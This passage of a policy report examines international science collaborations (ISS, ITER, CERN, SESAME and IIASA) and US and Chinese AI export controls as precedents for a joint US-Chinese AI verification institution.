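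When this work requires detailed designs, manufacturing data or software, the owner may mark the material as export-controlled or as commercial property. The recipient may use marked material only for the station, and needs written permission to pass it to anyone except its own contractors. Classified items may be transferred only if both sides agree, and the recipient must protect them at least as well as the sender does. These duties continue after a partner withdraws, though the remaining partners would have few ways to enforce them against it.

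If Japan wanted to install an experiment in an American laboratory, NASA would tell the Japanese engineers the voltage at the socket, the heat the cooling system can remove and the loads the mounting points can bear. It would not have to explain how its contractor made the cooling pump. If a fault in the pump's software could endanger the crew, NASA might hand over the code with a notice restricting its use.

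Companies have weaker rights than the agencies. The partners promise only to do their best to approve exchanges between contractors from different countries, and national law applies in full to those exchanges. This limit is serious because contractors build most of the hardware.

### Closed modules and their costs

These rules suit a station whose partners each design the inside of their own modules and agree in detail only on how the modules connect. For example, the American segment distributes electricity at about 120 volts and the Russian segment at 28, and converters let the two exchange power. Each side needs to know the voltage, the maximum current and what happens in a fault, but not the other's circuit diagrams. In 2010 the partners published a standard for docking ports that fixes the shape of the mating surfaces and the loads they must bear. Any country can use it to build a compatible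 port without seeing another country's mechanism.

Closed modules need fewer licences and let a partner change the inside of its own module without asking the others, but they can make faults harder to trace. In June 2007, computers that ESA had supplied for Russia's service module failed while a space shuttle crew was installing American solar panels. Engineers first suspected the American power supply, but the cause was moisture and corrosion in a Russian power-monitoring unit, as James Oberg, a former NASA engineer, recounted in *IEEE Spectrum* that autumn.

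In February 2007, a safety task force ordered by Congress reported that American arms-export rules threatened the safe operation of the International Space Station. Contractors made up most of the operations workforce, but the rules restricted their direct discussions with the partners' engineers. The task force wanted the State Department to exempt the contractors.

Export compliance costs are easier to find for the whole space industry than for the International Space Station alone. A 2007 US government survey found that American space companies spent about $49 million a year on compliance between 2003 and 2006, a figure that covers satellites as well as the station. In 2014, 16 years after the first module's launch, the United States moved the station from its arms list to the less strict list for civilian goods with military uses.

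### Congress, Russia and China

Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act in March 2000 because it suspected Russian organisations of helping Iran to develop missiles and other weapons. One section barred NASA from making extra payments to the Russian space agency for the International Space Station unless the president determined that Russia was working to prevent such help. The main exception was for emergencies that threatened the crew's lives.

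The ban mattered most after the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. While NASA grounded its remaining shuttles, only Russian spacecraft could take people and supplies to the station, and NASA could not simply buy more of them. Russia's obligation to provide escape craft for American astronauts was also due to end in 2006. In November 2005 Congress amended the act to allow payments until the start of 2012, and later extended the deadline. In 2019 NASA's inspector general put the agency's purchases of Soyuz seats from 2006 to 2020 at about 70 seats, for $3.9 billion.

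Congress had tried to punish Russia over Iran but relented because the space station needed Russian spacecraft. The United States did not depend on China in this way, and in April 2011 Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, had a ban on cooperation with China added to a spending law. Congress has since renewed the ban, known as the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from using its funds for bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically authorises it. Later versions allow an exception if NASA consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the work will not pass on sensitive technology. NASA used this exception in 2023 so that American researchers could apply to study moon samples from a Chinese probe.

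Officials may apply such a law more widely than its wording requires. In 2013 a NASA centre in California barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars. Wolf objected that his amendment did not cover multilateral meetings, and NASA reversed the decision. A similar law could block a verifier that the United States and China ran alone, but might allow one with several other members. The Wolf Amendment does not cover ITER, because ITER has seven members and receives its American money from the Department of Energy.

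### ITER: shared inventions and private methods

China is a full member of ITER, so the agreement had to settle what each member could learn from the others' companies. The agreement's annex on intellectual property separates what members and their suppliers create during the project from what they already had or developed elsewhere.

A member or company that invents something for ITER owns the invention. The owner must give the other members a free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the owner may charge them, but on terms no worse than it offers anyone else. The ITER Organization owns what its staff invent and licenses it to members on similar terms. These licences continue even if a member withdraws. Licences for companies in non-member countries must follow rules that the council adopts unanimously.

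Older trade secrets have more protection. Suppose a Japanese company makes part of one of ITER's microwave tubes by a secret process it developed years earlier. The ITER Organization must receive a free licence to use whatever confidential information it needs to run and repair the tube. India, another ITER member, has no right to the process. Japan only has to use its best efforts to offer India a commercial licence or to sell it the same tubes for research.

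Article 20 still allows national export law to block any of these transfers. It also commits members to use what they receive only for peaceful purposes and to keep it from outsiders who would use it for weapons. The scheme suits a reactor because a member can test whether a tube works without knowing how the manufacturer made it.

### Radiation-resistant chips at CERN

CERN publishes many of its electronic designs. In 2011 it introduced an open hardware licence that lets anyone copy and modify the circuits it covers. One of the designs available under it is White Rabbit, which synchronises clocks to within a billionth of a second.

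Some of the chips in CERN's detectors raise greater export concerns because electronics that can survive the radiation close to the particle collisions also have uses in nuclear weapons and military satellites. International control lists cover chips rated for a total dose of 5,000 grays or more, and some detector chips have to withstand at least 100,000. In the 1990s CERN's designers avoided specialised military chip-makers by adapting an ordinary commercial manufacturing process, changing the layout of the transistors so that radiation did less damage. Export controls can still apply to these chips because the lists are based on what a chip can withstand rather than on who made it.

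### American controls on AI

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. It has revised the limits several times. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the chip controls with helping American companies stay ahead, though Chinese rivals are finding ways around them.

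*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) notes that until June 2026, export controls in AI were used almost entirely for chips. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The government feared that users could bypass the safeguards and get help with cyberattacks, while Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and the consequences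 minor. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

The department can issue such a letter without public notice. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used similar letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. The verifier's American builders could receive such a letter at any time, and their Chinese colleagues would lose access the same day.

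Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that using a model over the internet probably does not count as an export, because the user never sees the weights or source code. This argument would be little help to the engineers of a verifier, who would need to examine both. Rozenshtein considered weights the "cleanest fit" for export control.

An older American rule would affect a mixed team every day. If someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that nationals of partner countries can receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the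 licence arrives. American policy is to refuse Chinese nationals access to technical data on the arms list.

On a team of 40 engineers, half of them Chinese, the American side might therefore have to file 20 applications before everyone could read the same file. Even experts from friendly countries such as Canada and Britain can wait a month or more for permission to see certain biological information, according to Lawfare. American law would still apply if the laboratory moved to Geneva, because it also covers the release of controlled technology abroad to nationals of a third country.

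Export controls would especially complicate security testing. A model's answers can contain controlled information, as Just Security explained, so an engineer testing whether the verifier could help with a cyberattack might receive information that required a licence. The team might not know this until they saw the answer.

The American government also reviews advanced models before release, under an unpublished framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It covers closed models with leading capabilities but not open ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A joint team that wanted to build its verifier from a leading American closed model could not be sure that its Chinese members would be allowed to inspect the model.

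### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the draft appeared, as AsiaOne reported.

The draft would ban some exports, including the core technologies of large models trained on the most sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies, including the design of advanced AI chips with stacked components, would need a licence.

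*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that a large model's core technology would need a licence if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or it ranked among the world's top ten. An AI agent's planning technology would need one if it could reliably break a task into 20 or more steps. A verifier that had to compare records from many data centres could well meet that threshold. The restricted list also includes tools that use AI to find security flaws, which a joint team would need to search for backdoors.

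The new rules would exempt technology that developers have already published through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but the rules would hardly affect it because its developer has published the weights. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, would not be exempt.

China would also leave access through websites, apps and programming interfaces uncontrolled. Chinese engineers could therefore let American colleagues query a restricted model running in China, but they would need a licence to give them unpublished weights to run abroad. The American order against Anthropic went further by restricting use as well as possession.

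An earlier Chinese rule could make it harder to repair the verifier. Since September 2021, companies have had to report security flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule also forbids people to give unpublished details of a flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. If the rule applied to a Chinese company that made the verifier's logging devices, the Chinese government could learn of a flaw before the American half of the team.

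| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on a joint US-Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment | In force | Licences needed to send listed hardware or design data to China |
| US rule on showing controlled technology to foreigners | In force | A separate application for each Chinese engineer who needs access |
| US order against a named model | Lifted for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but available for others | All Chinese members could lose access in a day |
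| China's restricted list | Draft, with registration already required for certain transfers | Licences needed to share large unpublished models, capable agents and tools for finding flaws |
| China's prohibited list | Draft | No transfer of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data |

American rules exempt published software, much as China's draft does. A team could therefore avoid many licences by publishing each piece of software before its members discussed it, which fits Bucknall and colleagues' suggestion that rivals work in the open. Publishing first would not work for chip designs that manufacturers keep secret, or for a newly found flaw that the team had to repair before attackers learned of it. The ISS partners' approach of sharing the interface and leaving each module closed would also fail here, because a backdoor would be inside the closed part.

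## SESAME: a synchrotron shared by Middle Eastern adversaries

SESAME, the laboratory in Jordan whose members include Israel and Iran, largely avoids the problem of technical secrets by banning secret work. Its statutes, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English and Japanese in *中東における実験科学及び応用のための放射光国際センター(SESAME)規定*, forbid classified military projects and "other secret research". The laboratory must eventually publish its results or otherwise make them available.

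SESAME's main ring is 133 metres around. Electrons circling in it give off light, from infrared to X-rays, wherever magnets bend their path. Channels called beamlines carry the light to separate experimental stations, where researchers shine it on a sample and measure what the sample absorbs, scatters or emits. They can, for example, work out how atoms are arranged in a battery material or read a papyrus too fragile to unroll. Lausi, Gillies and Heuer reported five working beamlines and room for more than 20 (*SESAME*, 2025).

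### From Berlin to Jordan

In the late 1990s BESSY I, a synchrotron in the former West Berlin, was about to close because Germany was building a more powerful one across the city. Two members of its advisory committee, Herman Winick and Gustav-Adolf Voss, suggested sending the parts to the Middle East. Sergio Fubini, an Italian physicist at CERN, and Eliezer Rabinovici, an Israeli physicist, had been looking since 1993 for a project that Arabs and Israelis could share.

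The German research ministry wanted the machine dismantled by the end of 1999, and the group had no money to do it. UNESCO's director-general, Koïchiro Matsuura, covered two thirds of the cost with $400,000 from Japanese funds at his disposal, according to *SESAME* (Rungius, Flink and Riedel, 2022), a case study based on interviews and a visit. Russian scientists took the machine apart, and the crated parts went to Jordan in 2002.

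Rabinovici (2023) acknowledged in *From dreams to beams* that few first-class scientists would have come to use a reassembled old machine. In 2004 the project decided to build a new main ring and keep only the first two stages of the Berlin machine, which accelerate the electrons before they enter the ring. The old machine was still useful because it gave governments something to organise around. Rungius and colleagues thought winning support without it would have been much harder, perhaps impossible, though some scientists in the region resented being offered equipment that Germany no longer wanted.

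### Members that do not recognise one another

States that do not recognise one another are reluctant to sign a treaty together. SESAME's founders followed CERN's example and avoided this problem by having each government send its acceptance of the statutes to the head of UNESCO. The statutes took effect once six governments had accepted them. Iran and Israel are therefore bound by the same text, but neither had to sign it alongside the other.

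| Member | Dues for 2018 | Payment record at the time | Main disputes over recognition or relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | about $520,000 | Generally paid | Türkiye does not recognise it |
| Egypt | about $520,000 | In arrears | Broke off relations with Iran in 1979 |
| Iran | $913,000 | In arrears; sanctions blocked payments | Does not recognise Israel |
| Israel | $913,000 | Generally paid | Iran and Pakistan do not recognise it |
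| Jordan | about $520,000 | Generally paid | None with the other members |
| Pakistan | $913,000 | In arrears | Does not recognise Israel |
| Palestine | about $50,000 | In arrears | Israel does not recognise it as a state |
| Türkiye | $913,000 | Generally paid | Does not recognise Cyprus |

The dues and payment records come from Rungius and colleagues, and PBS's *New Middle Eastern Particle Accelerator's Motto is "Science for Peace"* describes the break between Egypt and Iran. Even names can cause trouble, and the statutes avoid calling the Palestinian member a state by listing it as the "PLO for the benefit of the Palestinian Authority".

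### Votes, beam time and entry to Jordan

Each member and observer may send two delegates to the council. Each member has one vote, as does UNESCO's representative, but observers, including the United States, China and Russia, have none. The council needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget, appoint the director or admit a member. There are nine votes in all, so six can pass such a proposal and any four can block it, which means neither Iran nor Israel has a veto.

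Expulsion is much harder because all the other members must agree, whereas CERN requires only two thirds. Removing Israel would take the votes of seven governments, so a single sympathetic one, such as Cyprus, could prevent it. The same rule protects Iran. Despite their hostilities, all eight member governments approved Iraq's entry as an associate member, according to CERN.

Researchers apply for beam time in calls that SESAME normally issues twice a year, and governments do not decide who gets it. The staff of each beamline check whether an experiment is feasible and safe, and a committee of outside scientists ranks the proposals on merit. The director appoints the committee's members for three years, and they serve as individuals. Between 50 and 60 per cent of proposals succeed. The main exception to this process is a beamline paid for by Türkiye, which will reserve some of its time for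 Turkish users.

Entry rules helped to decide SESAME's site, because scientists from every member had to be able to reach the laboratory. Seven members offered 12 locations. Iran's entry requirements counted against its bid, while Jordan had diplomatic relations with everyone involved and seemed the most likely to admit all members' scientists. The statutes promise those scientists "free access" to the research but contain no clause on visas. In practice, Rungius and colleagues noted, an Israeli may find it easier to fly to a European synchrotron than to reach SESAME, a short drive from the border.

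### Unpaid dues and blocked payments

Dues for 2018 totaled about $5.3 million, of which the four members that generally paid owed about $2.9 million. Running the laboratory cost roughly $3 million, so SESAME had little income beyond those four members' dues and almost nothing left for new equipment. Electricity alone cost about $1 million a year, which forced the laboratory to stop work for several weeks in 2018. The European Union, through Jordan, funded a solar plant that has met the laboratory's electricity needs since February 2019.

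The statutes set penalties for late payment, but the council has applied them leniently. A member that owes more than a year's dues loses its vote, and one that pays nothing for four calendar years in a row is treated as having left. Bahrain paid nothing after 2005 but remained a member until April 2017. Rungius and colleagues suggested that one reason for this leniency is that expelling a debtor ends any hope of collecting from it.

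The council may also waive both penalties if the cause is beyond the member's control, which fits Iran's case well. In 2012, Iran, Israel, Jordan and Türkiye each pledged $5 million towards construction. Rabinovici had asked Israel's finance ministry for the money, and it agreed on condition that others joined. The other three paid, but sanctions stopped Iran from transferring its share, which was still unpaid when Lausi and colleagues wrote in 2025. Sanctions also hindered payment of Iran's annual dues. A joint project that includes a state under sanctions needs a legal way to receive that state's money, and SESAME's founders did not arrange one.

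The pledges nevertheless persuaded outsiders to contribute. The European Union gave CERN €5 million to help SESAME obtain the magnets for the new ring, and Italy paid for other components and a guest house. Laboratories in Germany, Switzerland and Britain donated much of the beamline equipment. Rungius and colleagues put the EU's total support at €17 million to €18 million over about 15 years.

Donors have influenced SESAME without having votes. At the planning stage, the EU was willing to pay for the main ring only if the designers raised its energy enough to compete with newer machines. The higher energy improved the laboratory but required a larger and more expensive ring than the members had first planned.

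### Assassinations and political quarrels

In January 2010 a motorcycle bomb killed Massoud Ali Mohammadi, an Iranian physicist, outside his home in Tehran. He had attended a SESAME council meeting in Jordan several days earlier. Iran blamed the United States and Israel, but the council still held its next meeting six months later, CBS News reported. Majid Shahriari, a second Iranian physicist in the collaboration, was killed in another bombing that year. He also worked on Iran's nuclear programme, which is far more likely to have been the motive than his work on SESAME.

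Between the two killings, Israeli commandos boarded a ship trying to break the blockade of Gaza and killed nine Turkish activists. Khaled Toukan, SESAME's Jordanian director, later called it "a very tense moment". Less than two years after the raid, Israel and Türkiye both joined the construction pledge.

Governments have still used the laboratory to show displeasure. Middle East Eye reported that Israel's science minister stayed away from the opening in May 2017 because of a quarrel with Jordan. Rabinovici, who was there, was struck that the delegates listened to one another's speeches without walking out.

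### What happened in the wars after October 2023

Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, cancelled his fourth visit to SESAME, planned for 8 October 2023, after the Hamas attack the day before. More than a year later he told the magazine Horizons (*Can research bring peace to the Middle East*, 2024) that he doubted he could persuade his students to go. The magazine also approached nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt, but none would comment publicly. Serdar Altın, a Turkish physicist, did return in 2024. The laboratory's new beamline for three-dimensional X-ray imaging received its first users in February of that year.

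Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. King Abdullah II said Jordan would not become a battleground, according to *King chairs National Security Council meeting on Israeli aggression against Iran* (2025) on his website. Less than four months later, SESAME opened its eleventh call for proposals, covering experiments between April and September 2026. The *SESAME call for proposals* shows no sign that SESAME had changed its normal procedure.

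The next war began a month before that period was due to start, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Jordan, SESAME's neutral host, also came under attack. By 10 March its king was reviewing measures against "attacks targeting Jordan", according to *King chairs meeting at crisis centre to review readiness of state agencies* (2026) on King Abdullah II's website. In June the United States and Iran announced a deal to end the war, but Iranian state media reported new American strikes in July, according to the Jordan Times' *US strikes hit Iranian city home to nuclear plant* (2026).

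SESAME's council met on 19 and 20 May at the European synchrotron in Grenoble, France. The host's account, ESRF (2026), lists all eight members, including Iran and Israel, but does not record which of them sent delegates. The council had also met in Paris in 2018, so meeting abroad was not in itself a sign of trouble.

The timetable slipped by three months. In December 2025, Ankara University's *SESAME call for proposals announcement* (2025) gave October 2026 to March 2027 as the next period for experiments, but the twelfth call, in PaN-Training's *SESAME call for proposals*, covers January to June 2027. SESAME's notice gives no reason for the delay. The war is the obvious cause, but maintenance or a backlog of experiments could also account for it.

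SESAME thus kept its council and its system for allocating beam time through both wars. That is limited evidence that shared research continued, because an organisation can accept proposals online while its visitors stay at home. The notices and the Grenoble account do not show how much the machine ran during the fighting, or whether any Israelis or Iranians used it.

Membership has probably held up better than attendance. No member had left by May 2026. A science committee of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation became an observer in September 2025, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *UNESCO grants OIC-COMSTECH as observer at SESAME*. Pakistan is the member least certain to stay, and Lausi and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was inclined to leave. It was still on the 2026 list of members, but it could already have given notice, because a withdrawal takes effect only at the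 end of the financial year after the one in which a member gives notice.

### Does SESAME build peace?

SESAME has done well scientifically for its size. Its first call for proposals attracted 55, and recent calls have attracted about 150 every six months. When Lausi and colleagues wrote, the total had reached 1,038 proposals from 45 countries. By March 2025, less than six years after the first paper, researchers had published 133 papers from work done there.

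We can learn little about peace from these figures, because two groups can use the same beamline a week apart without meeting. Slides by Gihan Kamel, a SESAME scientist, list Israel, Iran and Palestine among the users' countries but do not show how often users from each came. The number of papers written jointly by scientists from hostile members would be a better measure, but Lausi and colleagues, who map proposals by country, do not report it.

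The personal accounts are mixed. Gorfman enjoyed working with an Egyptian beamline scientist and once shared the guest house with an Iranian. But he had already worked with Iranians for years in Europe, and he called SESAME "a drop in the ocean" as a way of building peace. He added that most of the staff took the bus home to Amman at four in the afternoon, so visitors saw little of them. The council may be a better meeting place, since its delegates meet regularly for years. Rabinovici compared its meetings to "a parallel universe" largely free of politics.

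Some users reject the aim altogether. One scientist told Rungius and colleagues that Israelis had every right to work at SESAME but that he would not collaborate with them, and that a group had left the room when an Israeli spoke at a users' meeting. Others suspected that talk of peace concealed a political agenda. Many Arab researchers valued SESAME for the practical reason that they found it hard to get time on European machines. The study rests on five long interviews and several shorter conversations, so it cannot show how common these views are, but it shows that scientists can share a machine without wanting to be reconciled.

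Even Lausi, who works at SESAME, and Heuer, the president of its council, concede in an article with Gillies that the project's second objective, helping hostile countries to work together as CERN did after the Second World War, "remains elusive".

### Has SESAME survived because it matters little?

No member's security depends on SESAME. It does no secret work, and about 60 synchrotrons operate around the world, so a government that left would deprive its enemy of nothing important. It would also save little money, since the largest contributors owed less than $1 million each in 2018. Staying commits a government to very little, because it can send a delegate to the council without sending any scientists to Jordan.

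The laboratory does have some links to security, however. Several delegates have close ties to their countries' atomic energy agencies, and Toukan has headed Jordan's while directing SESAME. Sanctions over Iran's conduct elsewhere cost the laboratory one of its largest contributions. Low stakes also cannot explain how SESAME got built, which took persistent scientists, three former heads of CERN as successive council presidents, and a great deal of European money.

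Low stakes are probably one reason SESAME has lasted, though a single case cannot prove it. They also help explain why it is short of money. Rabinovici wrote that he sensed "indifference to the budget" among many of those involved, and a government that loses little by staying may also see little reason to pay. Members of an AI verifier would probably have good reason to fund it, but also much more to gain than SESAME's members by obstructing it or leaving when a finding went against them.

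## IIASA: a US-Soviet research institute run through academies

SESAME's founders set it up so that hostile governments did not have to sign a treaty together. About thirty years earlier, the founders of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) went further by excluding governments from membership.

*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) covers selected parts of the institute's history, using archives and interviews with negotiators from both sides. McDonald worked at IIASA, and most of his documents are American. He wrote that a complete and balanced history had yet to be written.

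### Six years of negotiation

In 1966 advisers to President Lyndon Johnson proposed an East-West institute as one of several steps to improve relations with the Soviet bloc. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared the institute would undercut the American policy of not recognising East Germany, so Johnson postponed the idea. That December Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore it. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and son-in-law of the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin.

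East Germany remained the main difficulty. The Soviet side wanted it to take part because a seat would raise East Germany's international standing, while West Germany opposed its full participation in international bodies. In June 1968 the Soviet, Polish and East German delegations cancelled their trip to the first planning meeting, in England, because of a crisis over Berlin. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor who took part in the negotiations and became the institute's first director, recalled in a 1992 talk that the Western delegates discussed starting without them but decided that "no one would take it seriously". Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia that August, but by October Gvishiani was again discussing the institute with Western negotiators.

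The negotiators avoided the recognition problem by making the institute non-governmental. The East German academy could then join alongside a West German scientific body without either government recognising the other. Governments still funded the institute. American money went from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency, to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body, and from there to IIASA. In Moscow, the arrangement kept the Foreign Ministry largely out of the talks, which left Gvishiani freer to compromise.

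East Germany also affected the choice of site. France offered the palace of Fontainebleau and later other sites, while Austria offered a dilapidated palace at Laxenburg. France could match Austria's promised tax exemption only through a treaty between governments, which neither the United States nor West Germany would sign with East Germany among the members. Laxenburg was also cheaper. Delegates chose it in a divided vote on 6 September 1972. Twelve scientific bodies founded the institute in London on 3 and 4 October. Five were from the Soviet bloc, six from Western countries and one from Japan.

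Eleven weeks later the two German states formally recognised each other. By then, running the institute through academies had lost much of its original purpose, but ten years later the arrangement saved the American membership.

### Offices, votes and dues

On a walk in the woods during a meeting in Moscow, Bundy and Gvishiani agreed that the chairman of the council would come from the Soviet Union and the director from the United States. Raiffa dated the meeting to June 1969, but the minutes that McDonald cites are from 10 and 11 July. The minutes omit the agreement, and Philip Handler, who later took over the American side of the talks, apparently never learned of it, though his team expected the same division. Gvishiani became chairman and Raiffa became director.

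The draft charter of October 1971 required council decisions to have the support of three quarters of the founding members. With twelve founders, that meant nine votes, so neither the five Soviet-bloc members nor the other seven could pass a decision alone. According to Raiffa, the negotiators had spent years on the voting system, but the council voted only on the site and settled everything else by talking until everyone could agree.

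The American and Soviet academies each paid a third of the dues, and the other members divided the last third equally. Bulgaria therefore paid as much as Japan. Even countries that would have paid less under a formula based on national income preferred this one because it was simple and stable.

Accounts of the early funding differ. Planning papers cited by McDonald give a planned total of $3 million, including $1 million each from the United States and the Soviet Union, but Raiffa remembered each country offering $2 million. McDonald puts the Soviet dues for 1982 at $1.92 million.

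Daily work was not easy, despite equal money and matching offices. The Soviet deputy director had to countersign every cheque, and he was often in Moscow while Raiffa was in Massachusetts. Raiffa worked around this with $300,000 from the Ford Foundation, a private American charity. He spent the money and then asked the council to replace it, which it always did.

### Subjects and publications both sides could accept

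IIASA did no military or confidential research. The Soviet side preferred work on mathematical methods, and Western members wanted studies of practical problems, so the first programme contained both. Raiffa favoured problems decades away because governments were less likely to interfere with them. If a government did interfere, the researchers could turn to mathematical work for a time.

Some subjects were too politically sensitive to study openly. The Americans wanted a project on population, but Gvishiani said it would cause trouble in the Soviet Union, where officials regarded overpopulation as a problem of capitalism. Three years later, Soviet reviewers complained that the programme had nothing on population. Raiffa and Gvishiani then worked the subject into a new project on food and agriculture.

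In 1974 Raiffa proposed a summer of work related to the international negotiations on the law of the sea. IIASA's scientists could, for example, have modelled the economics of mining metals from the seabed. The council refused because the subject was too political. An AI verifier would have to deal with politically disputed subjects from the start.

The Soviet-bloc members and Japan wanted national members to approve publications in advance. Instead, the members agreed that each publication would carry a notice describing it as the independent view of its authors, so the Soviet academy could let a paper appear without endorsing it. Such a notice would not work for a verifier's findings, which would have little force if the institution behind them did not endorse them.

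### The spying allegations and the American withdrawal

Raiffa tried to make the institute useless to spies. He kept no confidential files and never locked his office, and he tolerated colleagues whom others suspected of working for intelligence services. McDonald thought the suspected Soviet and East European agents were probably there mainly to watch their own nationals.

In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* alleged that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, was involved in espionage over North Sea oil. He denied it but resigned at once and went home. American officials may also have worried about the institute's computers. IIASA's *From Cold War bridge to global mediator* (2026) reports that for part of the Cold War the only direct computer link between Moscow and Washington ran through Laxenburg. Such a link could matter to security even if all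 the research was public.

The American government had given other reasons when it began to withdraw. In 1981 the Reagan administration halved the budget of the NSF division that paid for IIASA, and the division stopped funding the institute. The stated reasons were other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration cut it again for 1983 and added national security as a reason. Congress rejected the first three reasons but left the security question to the president, though it doubted that anyone had fully evaluated the evidence.

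On 20 March 1982 George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, told the National Academy of Sciences that the government had completely withdrawn its support for IIASA. He mentioned Soviet "abuse" of the institute, but also martial law in Poland, which had nothing to do with IIASA. The academy had reviewed classified documents and still wanted to stay, but it gave notice and left at the end of the year.

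How much spying took place is still disputed. McDonald reported, without trying to settle the question, that some people saw clear proof of Soviet misuse in the classified record, while others called the record an embarrassment to American intelligence. Meadows (1987), an environmental scientist who had worked with IIASA researchers, called the charge "laughable" because the computers were antiquated and the scientists were experts on subjects such as water pollution. She was campaigning for the funding, so her view is not neutral. But the administration cut the money before it gave security as a reason, which suggests that concern about spying was at most part of the motive.

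### How the American membership survived

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, took over the American membership on 1 January 1983. That year it raised $1.15 million from foundations and companies, which covered 57 per cent of its dues. Full dues would therefore have been about $2.02 million, consistent with the 1982 Soviet figure plus the 6 per cent increase for 1983. Meadows put the cancelled American allocation at $2.3 million, which may include the government's supplements to American researchers' salaries.

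The Soviet Union almost left as well. Senior officials in Moscow saw little reason to pay when Washington did not, and they decided to withdraw in 1982. Gvishiani lobbied his superior, Guri Marchuk, who persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and soon to lead the country, that the country should stay. The Soviet academy kept paying $1.92 million a year but did not pay the later increases.

Britain's membership had the same legal form, but it ended after the Royal Society withdrew and the engineering body that agreed to replace it could not raise the money. The American Academy could draw on large private foundations interested in the subject, and McDonald knew of no other member that had completely replaced its government's funding. An academy that gets all its money from one state, as the Soviet academy did, has no other funding to fall back on if that state withdraws its support.

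| Years | American member | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1982 | National Academy of Sciences | US government |
| 1983–1991 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | Foundations and companies, with some government project grants |
| 1992–2002 | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | US government |
| From 2003 | National Academies | US government |
| From 2026 | National Science Foundation | US government |

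US government money returned slowly. In March 1987 the National Security Council blocked a $500,000 grant for six projects, although Congress had provided the funds. Later proposals succeeded, but each took 14 or 15 months because of security reviews. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1989 that the United States should take part again. By then the Cold War was ending, and he wanted more research on climate change. Full funding resumed in 1992, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*.

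### The acid-rain model

IIASA's closest equivalent to a shared verifier was RAINS, a computer model of acid rain in Europe that researchers began work on in late 1983. Sulphur from power stations in one country was falling on forests and lakes in others, and governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain needed to know which countries were responsible and what it would cost to stop.

The model estimated each country's sulphur emissions from the fuel it burned. If power stations burned 10 million tonnes of coal containing 1 per cent sulphur, and 5 per cent of the sulphur stayed in the ash, they would release the other 95,000 tonnes. The model then calculated where the sulphur would land, what damage it would do and how much it would cost to cut emissions. Users could also set a limit on the pollution reaching each area, and the model would find the cheapest combination of national cuts that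 met it.

In 1985, a group of European and North American countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent each. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did so without an integrated model. Equal cuts are easy to negotiate but can be wasteful. Suppose two countries pollute the same forest equally, and removing a tonne of sulphur costs €300 in one and €1,500 in the other. If each removes 50,000 tonnes, the total cost is €90 million. If the first removes all 100,000 tonnes, the forest gets the same benefit for €30 million, but the two governments must then settle who pays.

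Negotiators under the United Nations air pollution convention used RAINS from 1986. It most influenced the 1994 sulphur agreement, which set different limits for different countries. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* called RAINS the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement. That is the institute's own claim, but McDonald also described RAINS as the key scientific support for the talks.

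RAINS shows that governments can accept a calculation from a joint institute even when it affects what they will have to pay. They had good reasons to trust this one, which ran on an ordinary personal computer and let users choose between energy forecasts, including an official one. In 1996 the governments formally reviewed the data behind its estimates for two other pollutants. A sceptical official could check the coal calculation by hand, which nobody could do with the judgements of a large AI system.

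The governments also kept the right to ignore the results. While preparing a later agreement, they adopted one of the model's scenarios as a guide on the understanding that it "did not bind the Parties", according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 1999). A state accused of breaking an AI agreement would want the same freedom to ignore the verifier's results, which the other side would not want it to have.

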